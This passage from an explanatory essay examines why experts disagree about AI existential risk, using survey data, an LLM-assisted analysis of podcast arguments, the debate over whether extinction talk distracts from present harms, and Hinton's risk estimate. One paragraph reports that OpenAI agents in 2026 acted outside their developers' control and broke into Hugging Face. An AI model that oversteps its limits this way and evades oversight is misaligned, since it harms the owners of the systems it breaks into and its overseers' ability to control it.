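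Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers are familiar with these terms and worried, perhaps because worry led them to the job. Many people also know an idea without knowing its technical name. Although most participants were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

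If ignorance were the main cause, explaining the arguments should reduce the disagreement. Field tested this by randomly assigning each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of whether a course or a long discussion would change an expert's mind.

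The participants may be unrepresentative too, since about 90% of the people Field emailed did not take part. Experts who care about AI safety may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Where the arguments part

Surveys record opinions more easily than reasons. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to recover the reasons from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often concern AI. They used language models to do work that would have taken human readers a very long time:

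1. Two models each listed a guest's conclusions about AI and the claims that supported them, including claims the guest seemed to assume without stating. A third model combined the two lists.
2. The models labelled each claim as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement.
3. They paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, and kept the pairs in which nobody could consistently hold both conclusions.
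4. In each remaining pair, they looked for incompatible claims and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another one.

The researchers paired 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, which left 9,182 pairs after they removed those from a single speaker. The models classified 82% of the pairs as conflicting. The researchers then compared what the speakers disagreed about with what they talked about. If 29% of the claims in an argument concern causes, one might expect about 29% of the disagreements to concern them too.

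| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder of the disagreement was about definitions. The guests therefore disagreed much more about how AI would develop and what would follow than about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

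Koçak and colleagues illustrate this with LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks that many good AI systems can contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep changing themselves, and he argues that an existential mistake leaves no second chance. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, but Yampolskiy could accept that history and still deny that it applies to a failure nobody survives.

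The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Twelve guests made some version of it. Optimists most often replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and some added that AI would lack dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as "design versus emergence". The same dispute divides critics and defenders of the gorilla comparison.

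This method has obvious weaknesses. One podcaster chose the guests, and language models inferred their unstated assumptions. These inferred claims make up over 40% of the value judgements in the whole collection, which also covers topics such as jobs. If the models inferred uncontroversial values, the speakers would look more united than they are. In reply, Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which opposing experts talked to one another for months. Those experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and moved very little towards agreement.

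The small share of disagreements labeled as definitional may be too low. Two guests may disagree about whether intelligence brings power largely because they define intelligence differently, and a model could easily label this a disagreement about causes.

### Does the subject distract from present harms?

Mitchell argued in Toronto that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, who studies the social effects of AI, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature* have made the same criticism. Thorstad has added that companies can use talk of distant dangers to look responsible while avoiding pressure over present ones.

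An argument can be true even if it is distracting. If a superintelligence were likely to take control, discussing it too much would not make it safer. The charge of distraction therefore concerns how to divide attention and money, and does not refute the comparisons with gorillas and ants.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the charge that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. In experiments published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

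This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a person can worry about two things without worrying less about either, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to two places at once. Reading a few headlines is also very different from seeing years of news coverage.

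Swoboda and colleagues break the institutional version into four claims: that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer attention towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. For each claim, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

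Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have increased both investment and worry. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses, although Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

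They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported. Their examples show that politicians did not forget about present harms, but not how much more politicians would have done about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper concedes that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

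Other measures address both present harms and the risks from more capable systems. OpenAI's agents did harm in 2026 when they acted outside their developers' control and broke into Hugging Face. Closer monitoring of what agents can reach would help prevent another break-in and make it harder for a more capable system to gather power unnoticed.

### Hinton's 10% to 20%

In October 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction was unscientific and harmful. Hinton replied that the number conveys how serious the danger is. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, which gives Huang a financial interest but does not make his criticism wrong.

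Hinton has applied his 10% to 20% estimate to different events. On BBC radio in December 2024, he gave it as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. In April 2025, he gave CBS the same range for the chance of an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone. If half of all takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction from a takeover would be only 5% to 10%.

The range is also partly a compromise. Hinton said in 2024 that he himself put the risk above 50%, and that he gave 10% to 20% to account for people who thought it was lower. This is a sensible way to treat disagreement among experts, but the result depends on how one combines the opinions. If one person says 50% and another says 5%, the ordinary average is 27.5%. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives about 16%, and neither method is clearly correct.

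Huang is right that the number does not come from a scientific measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of millions of houses, but there is no such record for superintelligences. Engineers combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts to estimate the chance of a nuclear reactor accident that has never happened. Carlsmith combines the probabilities of six premises in a similar way, but his probabilities are judgements because nobody has measured rates to base them on.

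A probability can also express how confident someone is, and Hinton's number is meaningful in that sense. It means, for example, that he considers catastrophe less likely than rolling a five or a six with one die. Optimists who say the risk is practically zero are making an equally strong claim about an event with no track record.

Numbers can prevent some misunderstandings. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by "a serious possibility" in a report they had all approved, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% at least makes clear that he doesn't consider disaster more likely than not. But if he only wants to convey that the risk is serious, 5% or 30% might do as well, and it would be a mistake to use his figure in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

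Figures also lose their meaning when people repeat them without saying what they refer to. Von Wendt first wrote that Bengio had given a 10% to 50% chance of existential catastrophe at the Munk Debate. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

An average can mislead in a similar way. Kestin and Soares note that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%. Half the researchers gave 5% or less, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the mean. Quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound about three times as worried.

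Rough probability estimates are most useful for showing when people disagree enormously. At the Munk Debate, LeCun compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, while a one in 100 million chance means 80. Governments would have good reason to treat these as completely different problems. Whether Hinton says 10% or 20% matters much less, and neither figure shows which policy would reduce the risk.

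Waiting will do little to settle who is right. LeCun puts the chance that people survive the next thirty years at almost 100%, while someone who puts the risk at 15% puts the chance of survival at 85%. Survival is only about 1.18 times as likely on LeCun's view (1/0.85), so it would be weak evidence in his favour. It would be weaker still if Hinton's warnings had led people to take precautions, because those precautions might be why they survived.
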